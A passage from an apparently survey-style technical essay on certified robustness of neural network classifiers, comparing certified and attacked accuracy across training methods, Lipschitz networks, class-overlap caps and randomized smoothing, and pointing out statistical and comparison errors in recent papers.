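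Propagation tightness, the ratio of the width of the best possible bounds to the width of the interval bounds, helps explain the pattern. A value near 1 means that the intervals are almost exact. Mao and colleagues found that, at small radii, the networks with the lowest tightness had the highest certified accuracy. Those networks had kept weights for which intervals are loose, and the branch-and-bound verifier compensated for the looseness after training.

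At 8/255, the relation is less clear, and every certified network has a gap below one point. For example, a perfect verifier could raise C on the MTL-IBP network by at most 0.61 points. Any large improvement at this radius therefore has to come from training or from a different kind of network.

Mao and colleagues measured E with AutoAttack on the networks trained with PGD and EDAC, and with PGD plus a branch-and-bound attack on the others, where that combination was slightly stronger. Each E is still a valid upper bound on R. But SABR's small lead over PGD training at 8/255, 36.11% to 35.93%, is weak evidence that its network is more robust, because the attacks differ and the PGD network has no useful lower bound.

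On MNIST at ε = 0.3, TAPS has a certified accuracy of 93.95%, and PGD training has an accuracy under attack of 93.83%. The intervals for R don't overlap, so the TAPS network is more robust on these images regardless of the choice of attack, though the gap between the intervals is only a dozen images. EDAC has an accuracy under attack of 95.02%, so it could be more or less robust than TAPS.

Careful tuning also reduced the apparent progress of the field. In the earlier literature on MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP had 8.15% more certified error than the best newer method. With equal treatment, the difference fell to 2.48%. But some of the progress is real. The benchmark in the 2023 version of the *SoK* survey had listed best certified accuracies of 89% for MNIST at 0.3 and 51% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

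### Why a certified accuracy near zero does not show fragility

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity, stresses that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network can resist every small perturbation even if there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but if its margins are small, the certified distances are small too.

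A near-zero C reveals little about accuracy under attack, as two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 show. The EDAC network has a C of about 0 but classifies 42.48% of images correctly under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a network trained to imitate a robust one on unperturbed images only. It classified 81.32% of clean images correctly but only 0.52% under AutoAttack, so its C can't exceed 0.52%. Both networks would have a figure near zero in a table of certified accuracies. Their accuracy under attack distinguishes them, and the attack's counterexamples prove that the second network is fragile.

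For the EDAC network, R could be anywhere between roughly 0 and 42.48%. There is some reason to expect a value well above zero, because exact verification proved more than twice as many images robust as a fast relaxation did on the PGD-trained MNIST network of Salman and colleagues. But that network is smaller, and MNIST is an easier dataset.

Adversarially trained networks are hard to verify largely because many of their ReLUs switch between active and inactive as the input varies within the perturbation ball. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of such ReLUs by sampling 50 perturbations per image. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the share in IBP-trained networks was about a third of that in EDAC-trained networks.

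### Tuning for two objectives

Each row of the CIFAR-10 table shows a method at one chosen setting. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy against C, and researchers have usually published only one per method. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) instead compares whole Pareto fronts. A front contains the settings for which no other tested setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

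An automatic search found the fronts by modeling how the settings affect each measure and then trying the most promising combinations. Each method got 100 trials with each of three random seeds. Complete verification of all 300 networks per method would have taken too much computation, so the search used the share of images that fast, incomplete verifiers could certify. Only networks on the resulting front were verified with α,β-CROWN, with 1,000 seconds per image. When a front had more than five networks, near-duplicates were dropped first.

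The table compares some of the settings they found with those of Mao and colleagues. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Benchmark and method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 67.60, 57.11 | 76.33, 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, SABR | 77.86, 63.61 | 80.15, 64.44 |
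| CIFAR-10, 2/255, MTL-IBP | 78.82, 64.41 | 79.87, 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, IBP | 48.51, 35.28 | 50.98, 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, MTL-IBP | 54.28, 35.41 | 54.18, 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, SABR | 30.58, 20.96 | 42.10, 27.42 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, MTL-IBP | 35.97, 27.73 | 39.75, 30.67 |

The SABR network on Tiny ImageNet gained 11.5 points of clean accuracy and 6.5 points of certified accuracy without a new method. For CROWN-IBP, much of the benefit came from restoring the gradual shift from the clean loss to the certified loss, which later work had dropped. At 8/255, the search found almost no gain in C. All four methods it covered (IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP) contributed to the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

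Over three random seeds, they also found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, and they disregard differences smaller than that. The C values of IBP, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP at 8/255 range from 35.25% to 35.41%, which makes them indistinguishable by this standard.

A more serious problem is that researchers in this field commonly choose settings by test-set results. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a validation set made from 20% of the training images. The fronts chosen on the validation set were worse than the corresponding fronts chosen on the test set in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. They conclude that published results are substantially inflated. Part of the drop could instead come from having less training data, if the networks in the second search were trained on only the remaining 80% of the images.

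Every certificate remains valid after tuning on the test set, and C ≤ R ≤ E holds for the test images however the network was chosen. But tuning makes the results less reliable for estimating accuracy on new images, because it favours networks that happen to do well on the test images.

### What a time limit changes

Because C depends on the time limit, two values of C are comparable only if the verifiers had similar limits and hardware. Kaulen and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a shorter limit would change which settings look best.

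On CIFAR-10, cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds preserved most of the settings on the fronts. At 2/255, it reduced the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for ten MTL-IBP networks and from 1,585 to 227 hours for eleven SABR networks. The paper describes the saving as more than tenfold, but these totals fell by factors of 6.3 and 7.0. Cutting the limit tenfold can't reduce the total by more than a factor of ten, and it saves no time on images that the verifier settles within 100 seconds. Tiny ImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds, which saved about half the time.

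The 1,311 hours of computing time average 47 seconds per image, so at most 4.7% of images can have timed out at the 1,000-second limit. A few hard images account for much of the computing time and add the least to C.

Kaulen and colleagues recommend short time limits for finding good settings and long ones for the final figures, which seems sensible. Replacing complete verification with a fast incomplete verifier is riskier, because it can change which training method looks best. When they retrained published configurations at 2/255, CROWN alone certified 53.21% of images for IBP, 50.09% for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR. In the original publications, complete verifiers had certified 63.24% for MTL-IBP and 62.84% for SABR, about ten points more than any figure for IBP under the same settings.

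The fast verifiers could also rank networks trained with the same method in the wrong order. Among the ten MTL-IBP networks on the front at 2/255, the rank correlation between certified accuracy with CROWN and with complete verification was only 0.33 (1 would mean identical order), compared with 0.98 at 8/255. Some of the best settings at 2/255 may therefore never have reached the final stage of the search.

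### Learning from a robust teacher

A network trained only to resist attacks has high E and almost no C, but it may still be useful as a teacher. Melis and colleagues use one in AD-CERT, published in June 2026. The method resembles MTL-IBP, with a different attack term:

loss = (1 − α) × KL(teacher on x, student on x′) + α × IBP loss.

Here x′ is an adversarial example that PGD found for the student, the network being trained. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The student is trained to give x′ the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image.

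The ordinary PGD loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no finite optimum. The KL term is smallest at a specific margin, the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's two probabilities. If the teacher gives 90% to one class and 5% to another, the target margin is log 18, or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues hypothesize that this makes the loss smoother.

Their results, in per cent, use α,β-CROWN for C and AutoAttack for E.

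| Benchmark | Clean | C | E | Teacher's E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25 | 98.53 | 98.55 | 98.97 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85 | 93.98 | 94.64 | 93.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 | 65.08 | 68.39 | 72.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 36.69 | 41.99 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06 | 28.19 | 31.14 | 33.16 |

The gains in C on CIFAR-10 over the best earlier ReLU networks in their table are 0.48 and 0.32 points, both below the half-point threshold for variation between seeds. On Tiny ImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues has a C of 30.67%, 2.5 points above AD-CERT, at nearly the same clean accuracy. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of a new loss from the effect of better settings.

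Varying α on Tiny ImageNet shows the trade-off between the bounds. As Melis and colleagues reduced α from 0.05 to 0.0005, clean accuracy and E rose, while C rose at first and then fell steeply. Before C began to fall, the network's robustness was probably increasing faster than the verifier's ability to prove it was declining. After that, the verifier failed on networks that the attack still could not break.

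CC-DIST, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), also trains a student from a teacher, but the student imitates the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. Melis and colleagues trained networks with AD-CERT and CC-DIST using the same teacher and settings. At 2/255, AD-CERT had the higher C (65.20% against 59.80%), but CC-DIST had the higher E (69.97% against 68.38%). The intervals from C to E overlap, so either network could have the higher R. The shared settings were chosen for AD-CERT, which may have put CC-DIST at a disadvantage. CC-DIST's original C was 64.60%.

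### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant

SortNet, a different kind of network whose architecture guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1, has the best certified accuracy at 8/255. Melis and colleagues include it for comparison, and it certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images, over four points more than AD-CERT. At 2/255, however, it certifies only 56.94%, so its advantage does not extend to small radii.

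On ordinary networks, the Lipschitz bound of Tsuzuku and colleagues is loose mainly because the product of the layers' constants is too large. Building every layer with constant 1 removes that problem at its source. For the ℓ2 norm, designers often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The product of the constants is then 1, and the certificate needs only the margin from a single run:

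C(ε) = share of inputs with m(x) > √2 × ε.

Brau and colleagues give the general version, in which √2 becomes 2 for the ℓ∞ norm. One pass over the test set gives C at every radius, without a time limit that could leave inputs undecided. The bound can still be loose, because the margin may fall more slowly than the constant allows. Training must also produce wide margins, or the certified radii will be valid but close to zero.

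*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to networks with up to two billion weights. Its training method moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another instead of correcting the matrices after each step. The network mixes neighbouring parts of the image by shifting values sideways, which also preserves length. The table gives ℓ2 results for CIFAR-10 in per cent and includes AOL, an earlier Lipschitz network, for comparison.

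| Network | Clean | C, 36/255 | C, 72/255 | C, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, extra generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

AOL's clean accuracy is 13 points lower than the smaller LipNeXt network's, but its certified accuracy is higher at the largest radius, the same trade-off as in IBP training. Enlarging LipNeXt further without extra images raised clean accuracy but lowered C, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

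These percentages look better than the ℓ∞ ones, but the balls are very different. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which makes the conversion factor between the norms about 55. An ℓ2 ball therefore needs a radius of about 111/255, just beyond the last column, to cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. At that radius, the best LipNeXt network would certify slightly under 55.8%, about as much as plain IBP training and well below AD-CERT's 65.08%. LipNeXt had far more weights and data, but its training did not target the ℓ∞ ball.

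On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of full-size photographs, LipNeXt certified 41.2% of images at radius 36/255, and a separately trained network certified 22.4% at radius 1. Mao and colleagues had limited their benchmark to ℓ∞ because, they said, no scalable deterministic training method existed for other norms. That claim is hard to maintain after these results. LipNeXt's benchmark tables list clean and certified accuracy but not accuracy under attack, so the only upper bound on R for the network certified at 36/255 is its clean accuracy of 57.0%. R for that network therefore lies between 41.2% and 57.0%.

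Scaling has so far depended on leaving out attention, the central mechanism of transformers. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Whether overlapping classes cap certified accuracy

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow, possibly because some limit applies to every classifier. Zhang and Sun argue that such a limit exists, starting from the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. The Bayes error is above zero whenever the same input can belong to more than one class. For example, if the same blurred photograph could show either a cat or the back of a dog, any classifier will sometimes mislabel it.

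Requiring robustness lowers accuracy further near the boundary between classes. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 1 to 2, so the Bayes error is zero. But with ε = 0.1, the balls around 0.95 and 1.05 overlap, and no classifier can give the shared points both labels. Wherever it draws the boundary, at least 10% of inputs lose their robustness, so R is at most 90%, and so is C with any verifier.

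To turn this into a formula, Zhang and Sun spread each input's label evenly over its ball, which blurs the classes into one another, and prove that this never lowers the Bayes error. They then count a blurred input as lost if it is within ε of a region where another class is more likely, and add the remaining errors from uncertain labels. In the example with A and B, the formula gives the correct 90%.

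The formula can also be too strict. If class B is moved to start at 1.25, a boundary at 1.125 makes every input robust, because the balls of A end at 1.1 and those of B begin at 1.15. But the blurred version of A reaches 1.1, within 0.1 of the blurred version of B, so the formula gives a limit of 99.4% instead of 100%. In effect, it counts the perturbation twice. Its result is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound on robust accuracy measured on unperturbed test inputs, as in C ≤ R ≤ E.

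Applying the formula to images requires a further assumption, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Zhang and Sun estimate it by kernel density estimation, which spreads probability over a small region around each known image. Images are extremely sparse in 3,072 dimensions, so the estimated overlap depends heavily on how wide these regions are.

They estimate a cap of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The best certified accuracy was 62.84% when they wrote and has since risen to about 65%. For the two crescents of the Moons dataset, whose distribution is known, they calculated a cap of 85.72% and trained a network with a C of 84.24%.

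The accuracies under attack for MTL-IBP (67.69%), CC-DIST (69.97%) and PGD training (72.41%) are above the CIFAR-10 cap. They don't refute the cap, because E is only an upper bound on R. But if the cap is right, AutoAttack must have missed counterexamples for at least 4.9% of all images on the PGD-trained network. This is possible, since the PGD attack missed a larger share on two of the binarized networks of Jia and Rinard, although gradients are less reliable for finding counterexamples on those networks.

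The size of the cap is also hard to reconcile with how the images look. Zhang and Sun put the ordinary Bayes error of CIFAR-10 at no more than about 5%, so at least 27 of the 32.5 points of unavoidable loss must come from the perturbation. More than a quarter of the images would have to lie so close to another class that changing each pixel by less than 1% of its range, which a person would hardly notice, creates a conflict.

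Others have objected that the classes in real datasets are well separated, in which case small perturbations would impose no cap. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. This supports a Bayes error above zero but not a cap as low as 67.49%, because people can disagree about an image even when a change of 2/255 makes no difference.

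Networks tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and found 452 images out of 10,000 that the verifier certified for none of the six networks. If failures were independent, there would be almost no such images. The best network had 605 uncertified images, so it shared about three quarters of its failures with all the others. Class overlap could be one cause, but so could the networks' shared architecture and their training on interval bounds. For CIFAR-10, a different kind of network with a certified accuracy well above 67.49% at 2/255 would settle which explanation is right, whereas no attack result can.

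## Statistical estimates: test samples, random smoothing and mismatched comparisons

The bounds on R so far describe particular lists of test images. Users of a classifier care more about new inputs, for which a finite list gives only a rough estimate. This sampling error is separate from the uncertainty caused by undecided inputs. More computing time can settle undecided inputs but does not reduce the sampling error, and a larger sample leaves about the same share undecided.

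### Limits for a random sample

Suppose someone draws 100 inputs at random. A sound verifier proves 60 of them robust, an attack breaks 25, and 15 stay undecided. For these 100 inputs, R is certainly between 60% and 75%.

Each end of that interval needs an allowance for sampling error before the interval can apply to the population the inputs came from. The Clopper–Pearson method computes this allowance exactly from the binomial distribution. The lower limit is 49.7%, the certification rate at which the probability of 60 or more successes in 100 draws is 2.5%. At lower rates, the probability is smaller. The upper limit is 83.1%, the rate at which the probability of 75 or fewer unbroken inputs is 2.5%. Each limit fails at most 2.5% of the time, so with 95% confidence the population's R lies between about 50% and 83%.

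The table compares two ways of narrowing that interval.

| Sample | 95% interval for the population's R |
|---|---|
| 100 inputs: 60 certified, 25 broken, 15 undecided | 50% to 83% |
| 100 inputs, all decided: 68 robust, 32 broken | 58% to 77% |
| 1,000 inputs: 600 certified, 250 broken, 150 undecided | 57% to 78% |
| Unlimited inputs in the same proportions | 60% to 75% |

Settling all 15 undecided inputs helps about as much as testing ten times as many inputs. With 10,000 images, as in the CIFAR-10 test set, each limit is at most about one percentage point from the measured share, so undecided inputs often add more uncertainty than sampling does. Maleki and Adibi probably used 50 images, and with that few, sampling error is the main source of uncertainty. LP-NN's certified accuracy of 78% at ε = 0.2 has a lower limit of 64%, and Grad-NN's 72% accuracy under attack has an upper limit of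 84%, so one cannot tell from this sample which network is more robust in general.

Very small samples are especially weak evidence that a rate is near zero. If a verifier certifies none of ten random inputs, the one-sided 95% upper limit c on certified accuracy solves (1 − c)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives about 26%. Getting the limit below 1% would take 299 random inputs with none certified.

Even the 26% figure assumes that the images were drawn at random. Mao and colleagues computed their near-zero certified accuracies on the first ten images of the test set, which are the same for every network and every researcher. If the order of the file is related to class or difficulty, these ten may be unrepresentative, and the binomial formula doesn't account for that. Choosing ten images at random would have taken no extra computation.

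Other selection rules change what the result estimates. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, tests language models that read a description of network traffic and name the type of attack. Most of the test subsets contain 40 examples of each class, so their percentages give every class equal weight. On a real network, where harmless traffic usually far outnumbers attacks, the share of certified inputs could be quite different.

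### Randomized smoothing

The certificate itself can also depend on sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any base classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f most often assigns to copies of x with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. A small adversarial change to x shifts the distribution of these noisy copies only slightly, so the share that f assigns to each class can change only by a limited amount.

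Let p₁ be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning class, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Let z(p) be the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same class everywhere within the ℓ2 distance

r = (σ/2) × (z(p₁) − z(p₂)).

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius r is 0.64. The difference z(p₁) − z(p₂) takes the place of the score margin. As Cohen and colleagues note, later work proved that moving the input by a distance d changes z(p) by at most d/σ for any class probability p. The difference therefore shrinks by at most 2d/σ and stays positive as long as d is less than r. This is a Lipschitz certificate like that of Tsuzuku and colleagues, except that the constant comes from the noise rather than the network's weights.

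The original proof is based on the worst base classifier consistent with p₁. For two classes, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. Shifting the input by d lowers the winning class's share of the vote to the probability whose z is z(p₁) − d/σ, which stays above one half as long as d is less than σz(p₁). No larger radius can be proved from p₁ and p₂ alone, but the certificate can still be very loose for a particular f. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which g gives the same answer everywhere, yet the radius certified by the formula can be arbitrarily close to zero. R − C can therefore be large for smoothed classifiers too.

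Because the method uses only f's answers, it works for networks far too large for the verifiers in earlier sections. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. Seven years later, the deterministic LipNeXt network from the previous section certified 22.4% at radius 1. The disadvantages of smoothing are that each prediction requires many runs of f and each certificate holds only with high probability.

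### Estimating the votes

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it in two steps. It first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies, counts the votes for that class, and computes a Clopper–Pearson lower limit on p₁ that is too high with probability at most α. The second step uses fresh copies because reusing the first 100 would tend to overstate the winner's share. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p₁. Using that bound simplifies the radius to σz(p₁), and the procedure then substitutes the lower limit for p₁.

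The procedure abstains if the lower limit is not above one half. An abstention counts as an undecided input, so it lowers C without making it unsound.

The number of noisy copies also limits the radius that can be certified. If all n copies get the same class, the lower limit on that class's probability is only α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is therefore 3.81σ, even for a classifier that always gives the same answer. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, all with the same class. For σ = 0.25 the largest possible radius is 0.95, which is why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 25% at radius 0.75 and 0% at radius 1. The paper's summary table wrongly attributes a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2 on ImageNet to σ = 0.5, for which the largest possible radius is 1.9. The detailed results list the 19% under σ = 1, so the corresponding clean accuracy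 is 44%, not 57%.

Li uses 200 copies, because each one requires a run of a language model with eight billion weights. With that many copies, the largest radius Li can certify at σ = 0.25 is 0.456. The median certified radius is also 0.456 for three of the four combinations of model and dataset that Li certifies well with the standard training recipe. In those three, at least half of the certified inputs had unanimous votes, so the number of copies limits the medians, and the models' actual radii could be much larger.

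### How false certificates add up

Each certificate has a small chance of being false, so a certified accuracy from smoothing is not strictly a lower bound on R. If g is not robust on an input, the chance of a certificate for that input is at most α, so the expected number of false certificates over N inputs is at most αN. To limit the chance of any false certificate among the N inputs to at most α, it is enough to allow each an error of α/N (the union bound, or Bonferroni correction). The table uses α = 0.001, as Cohen and colleagues did, with 100,000 noisy copies per input. The second and third columns are upper limits.

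| Inputs | Expected false certificates | Chance of at least one | Error per input for 99.9% confidence in all | Largest radius at that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 3.81σ |
| 500 | 0.5 | 39% | 0.000002 | 3.65σ |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 0.0000001 | 3.60σ |

A simultaneous guarantee needs only moderately more copies of each input, because the number needed for a given ceiling grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Certifying 10,000 inputs simultaneously takes 7/3 as many copies per input as certifying one. If the number of copies is fixed, the ceiling falls instead, and it falls further when there are few copies. For the 160 inputs of Li's CIC-IDS-2018 subset, with 200 copies each, a simultaneous guarantee would lower the ceiling at σ = 0.25 from 0.456 to 0.393.

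A bound on robust accuracy doesn't require every certificate to be true, only that few are false. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise,

R ≥ [C − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/N) − ln(1/ρ)/(3N)] / (1 − α),

where R is the robust accuracy of g on the N inputs. With C = 49%, N = 500 and α = ρ = 0.001, this gives 48.0%. With 10,000 inputs, the correction is about 0.2 points. Cohen and colleagues call the difference negligible and report C without it, which seems fair given the size of the sampling error. For 500 random images, the lower limit for a share of 49% is about 44.5%, so the sample costs over four times as much as the false certificates. They took every hundredth ImageNet image, which spreads the sample evenly through the file but is again not a random draw.

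The error budget must also cover repeated attempts on the same input. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a method that tries to certify an input with 100 copies and, if that fails, with 1,000, then 10,000, then 120,000. Four attempts at error α each could produce an error with probability up to 4α, so the method gives each attempt α/4. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, this lowers the ceiling on the certified radius from 1.50σ to 1.41σ. The paper argues that an even split hurts the small early attempts, which are meant to save time.

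Estimating the runner-up's probability separately has a similar drawback. If p₁ is 0.6 and the other votes are spread thinly enough that p₂ is 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.77σ, while the shortcut p₂ = 1 − p₁ gives only 0.25σ. But the procedure must then bound several probabilities at once, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) divides α by the number of classes to allow for this. Cohen and colleagues found that the votes the top class loses usually go to a single other class, in which case the separate estimate increases the radius only slightly.

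### Sampled bounds inside a verifier

Smoothing certifies g but doesn't establish whether the original network f is robust. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) keep the original network and sample inside the verifier. Linear relaxations such as CROWN need a range for the input of every ReLU, and interval bounds usually make that range too wide. Their method, PT-LiRPA, instead runs random points from the perturbation ball through the network and uses the smallest and largest values seen at each neuron as its range.

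A sampled range is never wider than the true range and is usually slightly narrower. The lines meant to enclose the ReLU are then closer together, but they may fail to enclose it at points the sample missed. The resulting bound L can therefore exceed Φ, which would make the verifier unsound for that input.

Marzari and colleagues give two guarantees, the weaker of which is that, with a chosen confidence, the bound holds on at least a chosen share of the ball. For one end of one neuron's range, 4,603 samples give 99% confidence of covering 99.9% of the ball. Their formula uses this number for the whole range, but covering both ends takes about 6,600 samples. For a network of 1,000 neurons, the same formula requires 11.5 million samples per neuron. The remaining 0.1% of the ball may contain counterexamples, which a gradient-based attack can find even when random sampling does not, so a result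 of this kind should not count towards C.

For the stronger guarantee, which covers the whole ball, the method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. It widens each end of the sampled range by a multiple of the gap between the two most extreme values at that end. Each range then holds with probability at least 1 − 2p, and by the union bound all m ranges hold together with probability at least 1 − 2mp. For 1,000 neurons and 99% confidence, p must be 0.000005. The multiple grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, so it is about 10,000 times as large as at p = 0.05. The range therefore stays useful only if the two most extreme values at each end are very close together.

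This probability also depends on an assumption about how the neuron's values are distributed near their extremes. The theory covers smooth functions and large samples. Because ReLU networks are not smooth, Marzari and colleagues split each undetermined ReLU into its two linear cases and apply the theory to each.

The worked example from Marzari and colleagues, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers, gives some reason for caution. The network's true output range is −33 to 18.9. CROWN gives −42 to 24.3, and PT-LiRPA with the stronger guarantee raises the lower bound to −34.9, which is much tighter and still correct. But one first-layer neuron has a range of exactly −5 to 7, and the widened sample puts its upper end at 6.99. They point out that widened sampling applied directly to the output also falls short of the true maximum, which is why they combine it with a relaxation. The relaxation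 was loose enough here to make up for the sampling errors, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

On larger networks, they report certified radii up to 3.62 times those of worst-case verifiers, with at least 99% confidence. If each certificate has up to a 1% chance of being false, a test set of 10,000 inputs can contain 100 false certificates on average, or one percentage point of C. That is ten times the allowance for smoothing at α = 0.001, and this estimate holds only if the extreme-value assumption does. Reporting such certificates in a separate column from those of sound verifiers would be clearer.

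### Certificates and attacks in different norms

All these probabilities concern certificates that might be false. Even when every certificate is true, C can exceed E if the two figures don't meet the conditions for comparison.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents HyCAS, a network that combines limits on its Lipschitz constant with internal randomness. The paper reports ℓ2 certificates alongside ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, HyCAS has a certified accuracy of 70.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. A certificate at that radius covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius only 0.25/√3072, or about 1.15/255. The usual ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 has a radius of 8/255, about seven times as large, so it could push accuracy below 70.1% without contradicting any certificate.

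To bound R under that attack, the ℓ2 radius has to be

(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74.

The certified accuracies nearest to this radius are 23.4% at 1.5 and 12.5% at 2.0, both for σ = 0.5. The lower bound to compare with accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 is therefore between 12.5% and 23.4%, not 70.1%.

Even that bound depends on a doubtful step. Dhar and colleagues show that each block of the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, and give the same limit for any stack of blocks. But the limits multiply when one block feeds another, so the constant can reach 4 for two blocks and 1,024 for ten. Without a proof that the whole network's constant is at most 2, the certified radii could be much too large.

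### Different denominators

Li compares certificates with attacks on the same smoothed classifier and finds accuracy under attack higher than certified accuracy in every row. Li acknowledges that the two columns have different denominators. Accuracy under attack covers only inputs the classifier gets right without an attack, while certified accuracy covers all inputs and counts errors and abstentions as failures. The two columns also use different norms, ℓ∞ for the attacks and ℓ2 for the certificates.

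The attack and certification figures in one row can be made comparable. For the Qwen3 model on the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset at ε = 0.05, Li reports 91.4% under attack and 67.5% certified. The smoothed classifier is right on 79% of all inputs, so its accuracy under attack over all inputs is about 0.914 × 0.79 = 72%. The attacker controls 14 features, so an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 0.05 × √14 = 0.187 to cover the attack. Li's certified accuracy at that radius is 55.0%. If both tests used comparable inputs, R lies between about 55% and 72%.

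In this case, using the wrong denominator can hide faulty certificates. If they had raised C to 75%, above the true ceiling of 72%, it would still have been below the 91.4% it was compared with. The mismatch also inflates the gap between the two figures. In a row for the HIKARI-2021 dataset, the gap is 30 points, which Li attributes to the cautious limits that 200 noisy copies give. But the classifier is right on only 88% of those inputs, so 12 of the 30 points come from the difference in denominators. Raising the number of copies to 1,000 increased that model's certified accuracy by 4.1 points at the smaller radius of 0.05.

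A single certificate can also use the wrong denominator. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examines the released code of a smoothing method that filters out some of the noisy copies. The code divides the winning class's votes by the number of copies that remain, but the standard proof requires dividing by the number drawn. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 copies pass the filter and 5,400 of those vote for the winner. The code would use a share of 90%, which gives a radius of about 1.28σ, but the correct share is 54%, which gives a radius of only about 0.10σ.

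### Certifying one model and attacking another

Randomized smoothing involves two classifiers, the base classifier f and the smoothed classifier g, so it is easy to certify one and attack the other. A certificate for g guarantees little about f. Suppose f takes one number as input and is right everywhere except between 0.10 and 0.11. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, fewer than 1% of noisy copies fall between those values, so g has a certified radius of 1.2, but an attack on f succeeds at a distance of 0.10. Over a test set of such inputs, the certified accuracy C of g would be 100% and the accuracy under attack E of f would be 0%, and both figures would be correct.

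Cohen and colleagues plot such a comparison, with solid curves for the certified accuracy of smoothed classifiers and a dashed line for the accuracy under attack of an undefended network with the same architecture, trained without noise. The certified curves lie well above the dashed line over much of the range. They describe different models from the dashed line, so this does not violate C ≤ E. It is strong evidence in favour of smoothing, because the lower bound on robust accuracy for the smoothed classifiers exceeds the upper bound for the undefended network.

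A theorem can also compare the outputs of two different models. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) study networks that predict a number, such as a steering angle, instead of a class. They point out that earlier certificates guarantee that the smoothed prediction stays close to the base model's output on the clean input. But people use the smoothed model, so they need to know how far its own prediction can move. Replacing the base model's output with the smoothed model's in the earlier methods would invalidate their proofs, so Zhang and Frank derive a new certificate centred on the smoothed prediction.

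Even an attack on the right classifier can test something slightly different from what the certificate covers. The theorem applies to the exact g, but a deployed system estimates g's answer from a limited number of noisy copies and abstains when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie and force frequent abstentions. If an evaluation counts those abstentions as successful attacks, E can fall below C even though g never changes its answer. The comparison is valid only if the evaluation counts only wrong answers as successes or certifies a smaller radius, within which the winning class keeps a clear majority.

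## Competitions and tests of verifiers: when a certificate is wrong

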